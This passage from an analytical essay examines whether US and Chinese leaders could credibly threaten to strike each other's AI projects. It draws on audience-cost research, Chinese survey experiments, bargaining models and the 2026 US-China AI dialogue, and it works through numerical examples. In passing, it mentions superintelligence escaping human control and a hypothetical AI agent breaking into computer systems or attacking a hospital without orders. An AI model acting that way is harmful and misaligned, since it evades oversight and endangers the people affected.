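| −1 (the strike is popular) | 58% | 1.8 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 1 | 42% | 3.8 |
| 3 | 25% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 8% | 7.8 |

The polls can't give a value for s, but they suggest that it depends heavily on the war. In the 2023 experiment, Americans preferred a president who threatened an invader and then fought to one who stayed out, which corresponds to a negative s. AP-NORC's *Most say the United States' recent military actions against Iran* (2026) found that only about a third of Americans supported airstrikes on military targets in Iran, which suggests a positive s. China could do the United States much more harm than Iran could.

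Poor information makes the threat even less credible, because it lowers the expected penalty for retreat but not the penalty for a visible strike. If she expects to suffer the penalty of 4 for retreating only a quarter of the time, as in the earlier calculation, and s is 3, the chance of a strike falls to zero. The full penalty would have to be 23.2 to stop the project. Covert sabotage would lower s, but it would also lower the expected penalty for retreat.

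The result also depends on whose opinion she cares about. Suppose her party's voters want the strike, so that carrying it out gains her 1 and retreating costs her only 2. If she cares only about them, the chance of a strike is 42 per cent, just enough to stop the project. A small penalty from people who want the strike can therefore bind her more than a large penalty from people who don't.

### A president who wants to win the race

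In September 2026 Trump rejected calls for new AI safety rules in a series of posts quoted in Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'*. He wrote that the United States was ahead of China "and all others", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

Voters who believe Trump that the winner of the race wins everything would presumably be furious if he let China win. Their anger would make a strike more attractive, though it isn't an audience cost. In the example, if accepting a Chinese victory lost him 3 in support, this would cancel the 3 he would lose by striking, and the chance of a strike after a threat would return to 50 per cent. He has also presented his own strength as the country's protection, which would make a public retreat more embarrassing.

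His other claims would make a threat harder to sustain. He has said that the United States is far ahead, so he would have to explain why a Chinese project was dangerous enough to bomb. If China crossed his line, he could avoid acting by insisting that America was still winning, though the Pew figures suggest that many voters would doubt it. He has also dismissed warnings about AI from American companies. If he threatened China because superintelligence might escape human control, his opponents would ask why American laboratories could keep building it. A threat based purely on rivalry would fit his record better, but it would appeal less to Democrats and be hard to reconcile with his government's talks with China about AI.

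His position probably increases the domestic political penalty for losing to China more than the penalty for failing to carry out a specific threat. It gives Chinese leaders some reason to fear that he would act, but they could have inferred that from his posts without a threat.

### Other presidents and other democracies

A first-term president who seldom made threats would probably have more to lose by abandoning one, because she would face re-election and voters would find the retreat more surprising. If she were a Democrat, fewer of her supporters would consider American leadership in AI vital. Republicans would attack her for backing down, but she might care more about Democrats who had opposed the strike.

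In other democracies, voters may start from different views of force, as Germans and Nigerians did in the seven-country experiment. A prime minister's party can remove her at any time, so she could be punished sooner than an American president. But her party can also use that power to prevent a war, as Palmerston's cabinet did in 1864, and Chinese officials would have to judge whether it was more likely to punish her for backing down or to stop her from carrying out the threat.

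## Can autocratic leaders bind themselves, and could China's do so over AI?

Nobody can vote Xi Jinping out of office, but autocrats are sometimes removed, usually by members of their own governments. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that these members can punish a leader for an empty threat much as voters can in a democracy. If she is right, some autocrats can also bind themselves by making public threats.

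### When can colleagues punish an autocrat?

Weeks sets three conditions for a public threat to bind an autocratic leader. First, some group at home must be able and willing to act together against him. Second, its members must think worse of him for making a threat and backing down than for making no threat. Third, foreign governments must be able to see that he is at risk. Weeks sees no reason why officials would mind empty threats less than voters do, so she expects autocracies to differ mainly on the first and third conditions.

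Plotting is dangerous because each official depends on the others to join in. Suppose an official would gain 3 from a successful plot and lose 12 from a failed one, because the leader controls the secret police. He should join only if he thinks the plot's chance of success is above 80 per cent. If the police answered to a committee, and a failed plotter missed a promotion worth 1, any chance above 25 per cent would be enough. But an official who owed his post to the leader, and would lose it when the leader fell, might have no reason to join whatever the odds.

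The men who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 waited until they had the support of the KGB and of majorities in the party's main committees. Khrushchev had no police force of his own to warn him, and nearly all the top officials kept their jobs after he fell. Argentina's military junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. Kim Il Sung of North Korea, by contrast, once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and gave high offices to relatives. These examples show which leaders were vulnerable, but not that any of them lost power for making empty threats. Khrushchev fell two years after withdrawing Soviet missiles from Cuba, and his colleagues had many other complaints about him.

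Weeks considers the condition about foreign governments easy to meet. They only need to know that officials could remove the leader, not what officials think of a particular threat, and they can infer this from how earlier leaders lost power. The London *Times*, for instance, reported on Khrushchev's political troubles both before and after the Cuban crisis. New regimes don't meet the condition because outsiders can't yet tell whether the official rules are the ones followed in practice. Weeks doesn't consider a free press necessary, since senior officials will know about a threat and a retreat without one.

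Weeks tested the argument using the political scientist Barbara Geddes's classification of dictatorships, which is based partly on who controls the security services and appointments to high office. In "personalist" regimes the leader controls them personally, while in single-party and military regimes the party or the officer corps has more say. She then used disputes from 1946 to 1999 to estimate how often the target of each kind of regime would respond with military action. The table gives her estimates for a dispute over policy, with other factors held at typical values.

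| Government making the challenge | Chance that the target resists |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party regime, dynastic monarchy or mixed autocracy | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Weeks concluded that earlier researchers had found a democratic advantage because they grouped personalist dictators with other autocrats. Her results held when she left out China. She could not explain the differences among autocracies by how undemocratic each one was.

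Her evidence is weaker on why the differences arise. She measures resistance as Schultz does, so Downes and Sechser's objection that resistance is not the same as a failed threat applies to her too. The "mixed" group includes Iran after its revolution, South Africa under apartheid and post-Soviet Russia. Geddes had not classified these governments, and Weeks assumed that their leaders had no unusual ability to suppress criticism from colleagues. The low rate of resistance these governments met is therefore poor evidence that elites held their leaders to account.

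Targets may also resist personalist dictators because these leaders often weaken their armies to prevent coups. Weeks replies that the recorded balance of military capabilities did not predict resistance. But such records reflect troop numbers and spending better than how well an army fights.

### Does Xi still answer to anyone?

In 1999 China fitted Weeks's description of a single-party regime fairly well. Since then Xi has removed the two-term limit on the presidency and, in 2022, taken a third term as party leader and filled the party's top committee with allies. His foreign and defence ministers lost their posts in 2023, and in October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, one of the country's most senior generals. If high office depends on Xi's favour and the security services answer to him, China now looks more like the governments that face the most resistance from their targets in Weeks's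 data.

The political scientist Susan Shirk argued in 2018 that Xi had returned China to personalistic rule by dismantling the collective leadership that Deng Xiaoping and his successors had built. Joseph Torigian, a historian of Soviet and Chinese elite politics, doubts that the earlier institutions were so strong. He argues that personal prestige, compromising information and control of the military and security services did more than committee votes to decide the power struggles after Stalin and Mao. If he is right, Weeks may have overestimated how accountable Chinese leaders were even before Xi.

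Alice Miller, who studied China's leadership for decades, argued in 2014 that Xi's prominence reflected an agreement among senior leaders rather than a personal takeover. That became harder to believe after he abolished the term limit, but even a dominant leader needs generals and provincial officials to carry out his orders. Cai Xia, a former professor at the party's main training school who now lives abroad, wrote in 2022 that many officials resented Xi, but she thought only a humiliating defeat in war was likely to bring a change of course.

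If Cai is right, Xi has more to fear from fighting and losing than from backing down. The possibility of punishment then makes his threats less credible, as it can for an elected leader whose voters hate war.

The purges are also hard for foreigners to interpret. Dismissing generals shows that a leader is powerful, but having to keep dismissing generals he promoted may mean that he does not trust the people around him. Weeks's third condition requires outsiders to tell these situations apart, and even specialists who read Chinese documents disagree about them.

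### Protest as a signal

A leader whose colleagues can't remove him may still fear mass protests. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that autocrats can show resolve by allowing protests against a foreign country. Allowing them shows resolve because the demonstrators may turn on their own government if it makes concessions, and because the police find it harder to disperse them once the movement has grown.

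Suppose stopping a protest on its first day would do a government 1 unit of political damage. A week later, when the crowds are larger and people with other grievances have joined, stopping it would do 6 units, and conceding while the crowds are still on the streets would do 8. A leader who expects to concede should send the police at once. If he waits a week, conceding will do him at least 6 units of damage instead of 1, because he must either clear the streets first or face the crowd's anger.

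Allowing the protest resembles sinking costs as well as tying hands, because the protest could get out of control even if the foreign government gives way. Weiss adds that the danger of instability gives the foreign government another reason to make concessions. A leader who stops the protest early keeps his freedom to compromise, and foreign governments can see that he stopped it.

Weiss's case study compares two crises between China and the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The American government said it was an accident. Chinese authorities let students march on the American embassy in Beijing and provided buses, while Vice-President Hu Jintao endorsed lawful protests on television. Crowds threw stones at the embassy for several days and trapped the ambassador inside.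 In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter off Hainan island, killing the Chinese pilot. China detained the 24 crew members of the American plane for 11 days, but this time it prevented street protests. It released the crew after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death.

Weiss finds that China's handling of protest affected what American officials believed about its resolve. This evidence is more direct than what most statistical studies offer because it concerns the beliefs of the opposing government. But the two crises also differed in other ways that could have influenced those beliefs. In the first, the United States had bombed an embassy. In the second, it had not deliberately hit anything, and China had 24 detainees to bargain with. China did not threaten force and then back down in either crisis, so these cases illustrate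 how protest can convey determination rather than how the public punishes a broken threat.

### What Chinese citizens think of empty threats

Survey experiments have tested the punishment more directly. In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime*, Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults in three waves in 2014 and 2015. In the first two waves, 3,261 people read a Chinese version of Tomz's invasion story.

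Across the two Chinese survey waves, an empty verbal threat raised disapproval by 12 percentage points, compared with 16 in Tomz's American survey. Disapproval rose by 5.6 points in the first wave, a difference that could have been due to chance, and by 14 in the larger second wave. The table compares the combined Chinese results with Tomz's.

| What the government did before backing down | Rise in disapproval, China | Rise in disapproval, United States |
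|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat | 12 | 16 |
| Made a show of force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and suffered casualties | 13 | 32 |

The American penalty roughly doubles between the first row and the last, while the Chinese penalty barely changes. Fearon's model depends on the penalty growing during a crisis. If it doesn't grow, a Chinese leader who escalates gains no extra credibility from his public, though he may gain some from the military moves. Li and Chen suggest that respondents gave the government credit for showing its strength, which partly made up for the retreat.

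Most of the new disapproval came from people who would otherwise have been neutral. Support for the government fell by only 4.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance. Turning neutral citizens into mild critics is less dangerous for a leader than losing his supporters.

Communist Party members also punished the retreat less than other citizens did, by 6.3 points compared with 11. Li and Chen take this as a reason to doubt that members of a ruling party hold its leaders to account. But the gap is small for a sample with so few party members, and a party with tens of millions of members is not the elite that Weeks had in mind. An ordinary member can't remove Xi, and his opinion reveals little about what the Politburo thinks.

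The third wave tested a situation more familiar to Chinese respondents, in which their government promised troops for a United Nations peacekeeping mission. Disapproval rose by 8.7 points on average when the government failed to send the troops or withdrew them early, but did not rise when it kept its promise. About 62 per cent of the critics who gave a usable explanation mentioned China's reputation or credibility. These answers suggest many Chinese citizens value consistency for the same reason as many Americans, although breaking a promise to help is different from failing to attack.

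In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) report two experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes. One used a hypothetical scenario, and the other reminded respondents of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more of inaction after the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that the government did not carry out.

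The distinction matters because Chinese warnings are often vague. Before Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, a foreign ministry spokesman said the Chinese army would not "sit idly by". A well-known nationalist commentator suggested it might shoot down her plane. When she landed safely, many Chinese internet users were disappointed or sarcastic. The army then held large exercises around Taiwan, which the government could present as the response it had promised. Xi still began his third term as party leader two months later.

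Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked how a Chinese leader might get out of a crisis. In their 2015 experiment in China, respondents considered a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The researchers compared approval of a leader who simply made concessions with approval of a leader who conceded in one of five other ways. The leader could pledge economic sanctions instead of force, appeal to China's peaceful identity, cite the damage that conflict would do to the country's development, accept United Nations mediation, or give way to American military threats.

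The first four methods raised public support for concessions, while giving way to American threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and people with hawkish views. A Chinese leader therefore has several ways to make a retreat acceptable, much as an American president can cite new information, but they may not work if Washington appears to have forced the retreat. Because the experiment compares ways of conceding, it can't show how much a previous Chinese threat would have added to the penalty.

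These experiments don't show that Chinese people dislike firmness, and in a separate study of five surveys, Weiss found that Chinese attitudes were more hawkish than dovish. Internet users and elites were more hawkish still. But people can want a tough policy without caring much whether the government promised one. Younger people may be more hawkish than their elders, yet respondents under 30 in Li and Chen's experiment punished backing down by only 4.9 points, compared with 14 among older people.

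### Can the government cancel the penalty?

Censorship and propaganda limit how tightly a Chinese leader can bind himself. Censors can remove criticism of a retreat and state media can praise it as wise, whereas a democratic president can't order newspapers to stop mentioning her threat. If the public would impose a penalty of 4 for backing down, and the Chinese leader can avoid it through censorship and propaganda at a loss of 1, he loses only 1 by backing down.

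With the president's payoffs from the worked example, that would cut the chance that he carries out a threat against an American AI project from 50 to 25 per cent, too low to make Washington give way.

Those who think autocrats face audience costs can reply that suppressing protest is politically risky just when the penalty matters most. Police who drag away people waving the national flag make the government look unpatriotic, and the longer a protest lasts, the harder it is to stop. Foreigners can also watch for censorship. If the authorities delete angry posts as soon as a crisis begins, Washington can infer that they want to be able to back down, whereas a government that lets the anger spread gives up some of that freedom.

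The reply is more convincing about collective action than about opinions. Among respondents who disapproved of the government's conduct in Li and Chen's first wave, 52 per cent said they would forward critical posts, 23 per cent would write their own comments, and 24 per cent would do nothing. Li and Chen cite research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that Chinese censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but remove posts that could lead to collective action.

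Propaganda may require even less effort. Weiss and Dafoe found that citizens approved more of restraint when the government linked it to future success or reminded them of past injustice by foreigners. A leader can use such messages after he has decided to retreat, but the foreign government must decide whether to believe his threat before then, when it can only guess how well the messages would work.

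AI may make promises of future success less convincing. China's government can tell its people that it will recover an island when the country is stronger. That promise would be harder to make if the government had just warned that an American superintelligence would dominate the world permanently. It could still say that the American company had exaggerated, and few Chinese citizens could check.

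### What Beijing has said about American AI

Chinese officials have often complained about American AI policy, but mostly about attempts to keep the technology from China. When the Biden administration announced worldwide limits on exports of AI chips in January 2025, China's commerce ministry promised "necessary measures" to protect Chinese interests. In May it warned that people or organisations helping to enforce American restrictions on Huawei's AI chips might be breaking Chinese law. That was a conditional threat, but only of legal penalties for obeying an American trade policy.

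In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. He objected that others might be shut out of advanced AI, but he set no limit on what American laboratories could build.

The Chinese government came closer to acting against foreign AI in October 2025, when it announced new controls on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for research on AI with potential military uses. This licensing rule could have slowed some American projects, but it did not state a level of AI capability that would trigger it. China suspended the new controls within weeks, after Xi and Trump met in South Korea. The United States also made concessions, so Chinese media could describe the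 outcome as a fair exchange.

State media reacted more sharply to talk of bombing Chinese data centres. The Global Times editorial on the CNAS study promised that China would not let the "fantasy" succeed. It was meant to discourage an attack, but it did not specify how China would respond, and it set no condition on American AI development. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's main publishing group, but it is known for fiery language that the government need not adopt as policy, so readers would struggle to accuse Xi of breaking a promise made in one of its editorials.

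As of early October 2026, no senior Chinese official appears to have publicly threatened to sabotage or attack an American AI project if it passes a particular point, so China's leaders have no public commitment to break. Under MAIM, the country that is behind has the strongest reason to make such a threat. Chinese leaders may not believe that one laboratory's success would be decisive, or may think they can catch up. They may also prefer not to draw attention to an American lead.

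### Would anyone in China punish a retreat over AI?

If Xi announced a red line and an American company crossed it, the Chinese public would probably need some persuading that this mattered. In an Ipsos survey that Stanford's AI Index reported in 2025, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 per cent of Americans. The survey covered AI in everyday life, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the general population. Still, it suggests that a Chinese leader would have to appeal more to rivalry with the United States than to fear of AI.

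A dispute over technology can arouse national feeling in China when it has a Chinese victim. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior Huawei executive, in 2018 at America's request. When she returned to China in 2021, state television treated her as a heroine. But an American laboratory that trains a powerful model has not obviously wronged anybody in China. To mobilise people against it, the Chinese government would have to explain a technical achievement that most of them could not see.

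Wallace and Weiss compiled data on 377 anti-Japanese protests in 208 of the 287 Chinese cities they studied. Protesters could draw on a remembered war and a territorial dispute that schools and state media had discussed for years. There is no sign of a comparable movement against American AI, although the authorities could change that by encouraging one.

Taiwan is an even stronger case. A 2005 Chinese law provides for "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes, or if the possibilities for peaceful unification are exhausted. The second condition is vague, but secession would be a public event, and generations of leaders have said they would not accept it.

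Much of the pressure on a Chinese leader over Taiwan would exist even if he never made another threat. Suppose accepting Taiwan's independence would do him 20 units of political damage without a new threat and 22 with one, while accepting an American breakthrough in AI would do him 1 unit without a threat and 3 with one. The audience cost, which is the damage added by the threat, is 2 in both cases. But Washington would have far more reason to expect him to fight over Taiwan, because giving way there would hurt him much more. He might make an AI threat more credible by tying it to Taiwan, where most of the advanced chips used in AI are made, but he would then be starting a much more dangerous dispute.

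Senior officials could matter more than the public. The Chinese government declared in 2017 that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030, so its leaders have reason to care about falling behind. If Xi privately warned Washington about an American project, members of the Politburo, unlike ordinary citizens, might learn of the warning, read the intelligence showing that the Americans had ignored it, and know whether he had ordered any sabotage. Secrecy would not protect him from these officials as it protects a president from voters.

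An elite audience could therefore make even a private threat binding, which American voters cannot do, but only if officials receive accurate intelligence and can safely act on it. If Xi controls who sees the reports and who keeps their posts, he can tell his colleagues that the sabotage worked or that the Americans never crossed the line. His consolidation of power makes it less likely that they would punish him for backing down.

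### Would Washington recognise the penalty?

American officials would notice large protests in Chinese cities, but they might disagree about what the protests meant. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, foreigners could read a wave of state-led outrage as a credible sign that China is serious, as a bluff, as a distraction from problems at home, or as a sign of disagreement within the Chinese government. The buses that carried students to the American embassy in 1999 could be read in more than one of these ways.

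Suppose American analysts initially see a 30 per cent chance that China will carry out a threat against an AI project. They think a Chinese government that intends to carry it out would allow protests 80 per cent of the time, while one that is bluffing would do so 40 per cent of the time. If protests occur, the analysts should raise their estimate to about 46 per cent. If they instead think a bluffing government would allow protests 70 per cent of the time, they should raise it to only about 33 per cent. The crowds and the risk to the Chinese government could be identical in both cases, but only the 46 per cent estimate exceeds the 40 per cent needed to change American policy in the worked example.

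A penalty within the elite would be even harder to see. Weeks may be right that foreigners could tell Khrushchev was vulnerable, since Soviet leaders did remove him. But Xi has governed since 2012 without an open challenge, so American officials have no recent example of a Chinese leader's colleagues punishing him for weakness. They may still fear that Xi would act on a threat over AI, especially if they already expect dictatorships to stand firm. That fear would come from their view of Xi and his government rather than from any penalty they could observe.

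## What happens when both governments bind themselves?

When a president threatens China in public, both her own voters and Chinese citizens hear her. Chinese citizens may punish their leaders for obeying a foreign power. In the Chinese experiment on concessions, American military threats made a leader's concessions less popular. The same speech can therefore make backing down politically riskier for both governments.

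In the worked example, an audience cost of 4 for the president makes the chance of an American strike 50 per cent, which stops the Chinese project if China's leaders face no audience cost for giving way. If they face an audience cost of 5 for giving way in public, as in the earlier comparison with a private threat, they stop only when the chance of a strike exceeds 60 per cent. At 50 per cent the project continues, and the president has to choose between a strike and a humiliating retreat.

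Half of the possible presidents strike, with an average payoff of −1, and the other half back down and lose 4. The president and the Chinese government both get −2.5 on average. Without the threat, the president would have averaged slightly more than 0 and the Chinese government 5.8.

She could make the threat work by staking more. If the Chinese leaders would lose y by giving way, she needs an audience cost of at least 2.8 + 0.48y, which is 5.2 when y is 5. But they can reply by vowing that no foreign country will ever stop the project, which raises y. If she stakes 10 and they would lose more than 15 by giving way, they will refuse to stop even though every possible president in the example would carry out the threat, so the two commitments together make war certain.

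The outcome depends on which government commits itself first. If the Chinese leaders had made a vow worth 20 before she said anything, no threat could have moved them, and she would have done better to keep quiet. The danger is greatest when both governments speak at about the same time, or when one doesn't believe that the other would suffer for retreating.

### When the two sides can compromise

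In the example, the Chinese government can only continue or stop. A real government might accept a limit on computing power, a delay or some inspections. *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) examines how audience costs work when the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. In its model, a dissatisfied leader publicly promises to obtain a certain share and suffers a penalty if she accepts less.

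Suppose the river is worth 100 to each country and the downstream president currently gets 10. A war would be worth 40 to her if she is determined and 20 if she is reluctant. It would be worth 30 to the upstream prime minister, who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that she is determined. If he offers her 40, she will accept either way and he keeps 60. If he offers 20, only a reluctant president will accept, but his average payoff rises to 65. He therefore offers 20, and there is a 30 per cent chance of war.

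Now suppose that either kind of president promises her voters at least 35 and loses 2 in support for every unit she falls short. A reluctant president now needs 30 to accept peace, because 30 minus a penalty of 10 equals the 20 she expects from war. The prime minister's smaller offer has to rise to 30, which gives him an average of only 58, so he offers 40 instead and there is no war.

The other leader has learned nothing about the president, since both kinds of president made the same promise. The promise prevented a war by making a low offer a worse gamble for him. Tarar and Leventoğlu call this effect bargaining leverage and distinguish it from the information that audience costs were supposed to provide.

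A determined president does worse if she tries to prove her determination. If a promise of 50 won her a bigger offer, a reluctant president would make the same promise. To set herself apart, she has to promise so much that the prime minister would rather fight than satisfy her. He then knows she is determined, but they still go to war. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that when compromise is possible, public commitments cannot reveal resolve in a way that prevents war, though they allow that the older results might hold when the prize cannot be divided.

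Their later article, *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, finds that even fairly small penalties can reduce the risk of war through bargaining leverage, without being large enough to make an unwilling leader willing to fight. The reluctant president in the river example would already have fought rather than accept a share of 10, so the penalty only raised the smallest share she would settle for. In the AI example, an audience cost below 2.8 could only do harm, because there was no intermediate offer for the Chinese government to improve.

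In the 2008 model, only the dissatisfied side makes a promise. If the prime minister had also promised his voters that he would keep at least 65, with the same penalty for falling short, offering 40 would be worth only 50 to him. He would go back to offering 30, and the 30 per cent chance of war would return. With larger promises, there may be no settlement that both sides would accept. Without promises, a reluctant president would accept 20, and the prime minister would give up as much as 70. If she promised to get 60 and he promised to keep 70, she would need at least 47, but he would give up at most 43.

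How far this applies to AI depends on what the governments think they are competing for. They can adjust computing limits and inspections by degrees, as they can shares of a river's water. But a government convinced that the first superintelligence will decide the whole competition may see no point in a compromise that only delays its rival.

### Which leader holds out longer?

If the two governments can't compromise, the outcome partly depends on how stubborn each leader thinks the other is. Özyurt found that a fast-growing penalty for backing down becomes a handicap when war is very costly and stubborn leaders are fairly common. He also shows mathematically how this happens when both leaders' penalties are growing.

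Suppose a president and a prime minister are competing for a prize worth 10, and a war would cost 40. The president's penalty for backing down grows by 2 a week and the prime minister's by 1, so after 20 weeks the president would rather fight than back down. In the first case, each side thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the other will never back down. The prime minister knows that, unless he is stubborn himself, he must back down before the 20 weeks are over. In equilibrium, there is a 50 per cent chance that he does so on the first day.

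If the initial suspicion is 25 per cent, the advantage passes to him. Because he has the weaker domestic audience, he quits at a faster rate, and if he has not quit after 15 weeks he must be one of the stubborn ones. That is five weeks before the president's own penalty would have committed her to fight. Because she foresees this, there is now a 37.5 per cent chance that she gives way on the first day.

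Özyurt suggests this could help explain why leaders make explicit threats in some crises but not others. George H. W. Bush openly threatened Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, while he and Bill Clinton kept American policy on Bosnia vague. These cases fit the explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that both presidents cared more about Kuwait than about Bosnia.

### More disputes or fewer?

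These models mostly begin once a dispute is under way, but a government that expects to prevail also has more reason to start one. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated each country's penalty from its behaviour, then calculated the effect of increasing it. Counting each pair of countries once from each side, they found that a larger penalty makes a country start more disputes in 81 per cent of cases and stand firm more often in 78 per cent.

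A larger penalty for backing down gives a country more reason to start a dispute and its opponents less, and the second effect is usually larger. Suppose two rivals each have a 10 per cent chance of starting a dispute in a given month, which makes the chance that at least one does 19 per cent. A larger penalty for the first country might raise its chance to 12 per cent and cut its rival's to 6, making the combined chance about 17 per cent. If both countries had larger penalties, each country's chance would rise by 2 points because of its own penalty and fall by 4 because of its rival's. Each would then have an 8 per cent chance, and the combined chance would be about 15 per cent.

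In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's results, a larger penalty for one country reduces the long-run chance of a dispute in two-thirds of cases. An equal increase for both countries leads to more peace in 80 per cent of pairs. But the governments in the model know each other's penalties and have years to learn caution. Part of the gain comes from disputes that never begin, so it doesn't help two governments that have already made incompatible threats. The data also consist mostly of ordinary disputes, so they provide little evidence about a single confrontation between nuclear powers over a new technology.

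### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat to strike a project that continues will work only if the Chinese government believes that the president won't strike a project that stops. Suppose the government expects a 50 per cent chance of a strike either way. Stopping is then worth −7.5 to it, even without any humiliation, while continuing is worth −2.5, so it continues. An audience cost raises the chance of a strike if the project continues, and an assurance has to lower the chance of a strike if the project stops.

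Chinese leaders would also have to consider what the United States might do with its own AI after they stopped. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mainly want to prevent a frightened rival from attacking the United States, but a rival deciding whether to obey an American threat would want the same assurance.

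A president could try to assure an adversary by promising restraint in public and relying on voters to punish her if she broke her word. Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit them. The survey evidence is mixed. Americans in one experiment punished a president who joined a war after promising to stay out, but a later repetition found no such penalty. Patell and Guest also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, which concluded that audience costs can make assurances credible.

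Even if voters do object, the penalty may be too small. An audience cost of 4 would stop a president from breaking her promise for a gain of 3, but not for a gain of 50. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because the technology that makes the promise necessary could also make breaking it far more rewarding. Other countries would also find it harder to punish a state that no longer needed them. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which the government's intentions change. A restrained president may become less restrained once domination is possible, or lose the next election to someone who never made the promise.

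Spending money to look harmless doesn't solve either problem. An aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack before its AI is ready, so it would spend the same amount. Patell and Guest see more promise in having the United States put assets in escrow and get them back only if it keeps its word. This wouldn't depend on voters, but there is little precedent for it and the assets might have to be enormous.

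An assurance doesn't have to remove all doubt, however. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50 per cent chance that a lead in AI could be decisive, a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then gain that lead, and a 30 per cent chance that it would use the lead to destroy their government. The chance of all three is 6 per cent. If they rate the loss from that outcome at 100, their expected loss from holding back is 6, and an attack on American data centres with an expected loss of 5 looks worthwhile. A promise that lowered the last estimate from 30 to 20 per cent would reduce the expected loss from holding back to 4, and they would not attack.

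*Decoding Intentions*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), considers public commitments on AI more broadly. It counts policy statements, votes in international bodies and pledges to test models as ways of tying hands. It also warns that private companies lead much of the research and may have different interests from their governments. If a president promised restraint in the same week that an American company announced a plan to overtake all its competitors, Chinese officials would have to decide which statement to believe.

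### The American and Chinese talks on AI

China and the United States opened a new dialogue on AI in September 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in the United States as part of a round of regular trade consultations. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI.

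In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could bear.

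Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he didn't explain what they would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two sides had meanwhile set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

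None of this amounts to a promise not to attack the other country's AI projects. A president could personally order a missile strike on a Chinese laboratory and still meet the commitment to keep a human involved in the decision. The two leaders also didn't accept limits on how powerful their own countries' AI could become. Voters would struggle to say what would violate the "joint guardrails", so Trump would risk little by ignoring them. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Chinese officials could reasonably take that as better evidence of American intentions than a friendly announcement.

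The incident channel could still make a mistaken strike less likely. If American agencies misread a Chinese computing project, or an AI agent attacked a hospital without orders, officials could ask for an explanation before their leaders made public accusations. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, meaning statements a government can make without giving anything up, but think that repeated contact can help a government notice when the other side's aims are changing.

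### A way out for both leaders

Talks may also give both leaders a way to retreat. If China ignored an American threat, the president could announce that Beijing had agreed to negotiate, and some voters would accept this as a success. Chinese leaders could present a pause in their project as their half of a bargain. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who described relations between the two countries as based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". That description would make a joint pause easier to defend than obedience to a threat.

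How this affects the threat depends on whose retreat becomes cheaper.

| President's penalty for backing down | Chinese leaders' cost of giving way | Chance of a strike if the project continues | Chance needed to stop the project | What the Chinese government does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 40% | Stops |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 40% | Continues |
| 4 | 5 | 50% | 60% | Continues |
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 60% | Continues |
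| 3.5 | 1 | 46% | 44% | Stops |

If the Chinese leaders face no penalty for giving way, an easy exit for the president causes a threat to fail when it would otherwise have worked. If their penalty is 5, the threat would fail anyway, and the easy exit halves the risk of a strike. In the last row, talks have greatly reduced the Chinese leaders' penalty for giving way but have hardly reduced the president's penalty, so the threat works again.

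The last row holds only if voters would accept a real pause in the Chinese project as a success but punish her for returning with only a date for another meeting. An agreement with inspections would help them tell the difference. The 2026 agreements are too vague for that, and a president could cite them as a success whether or not China had changed anything.

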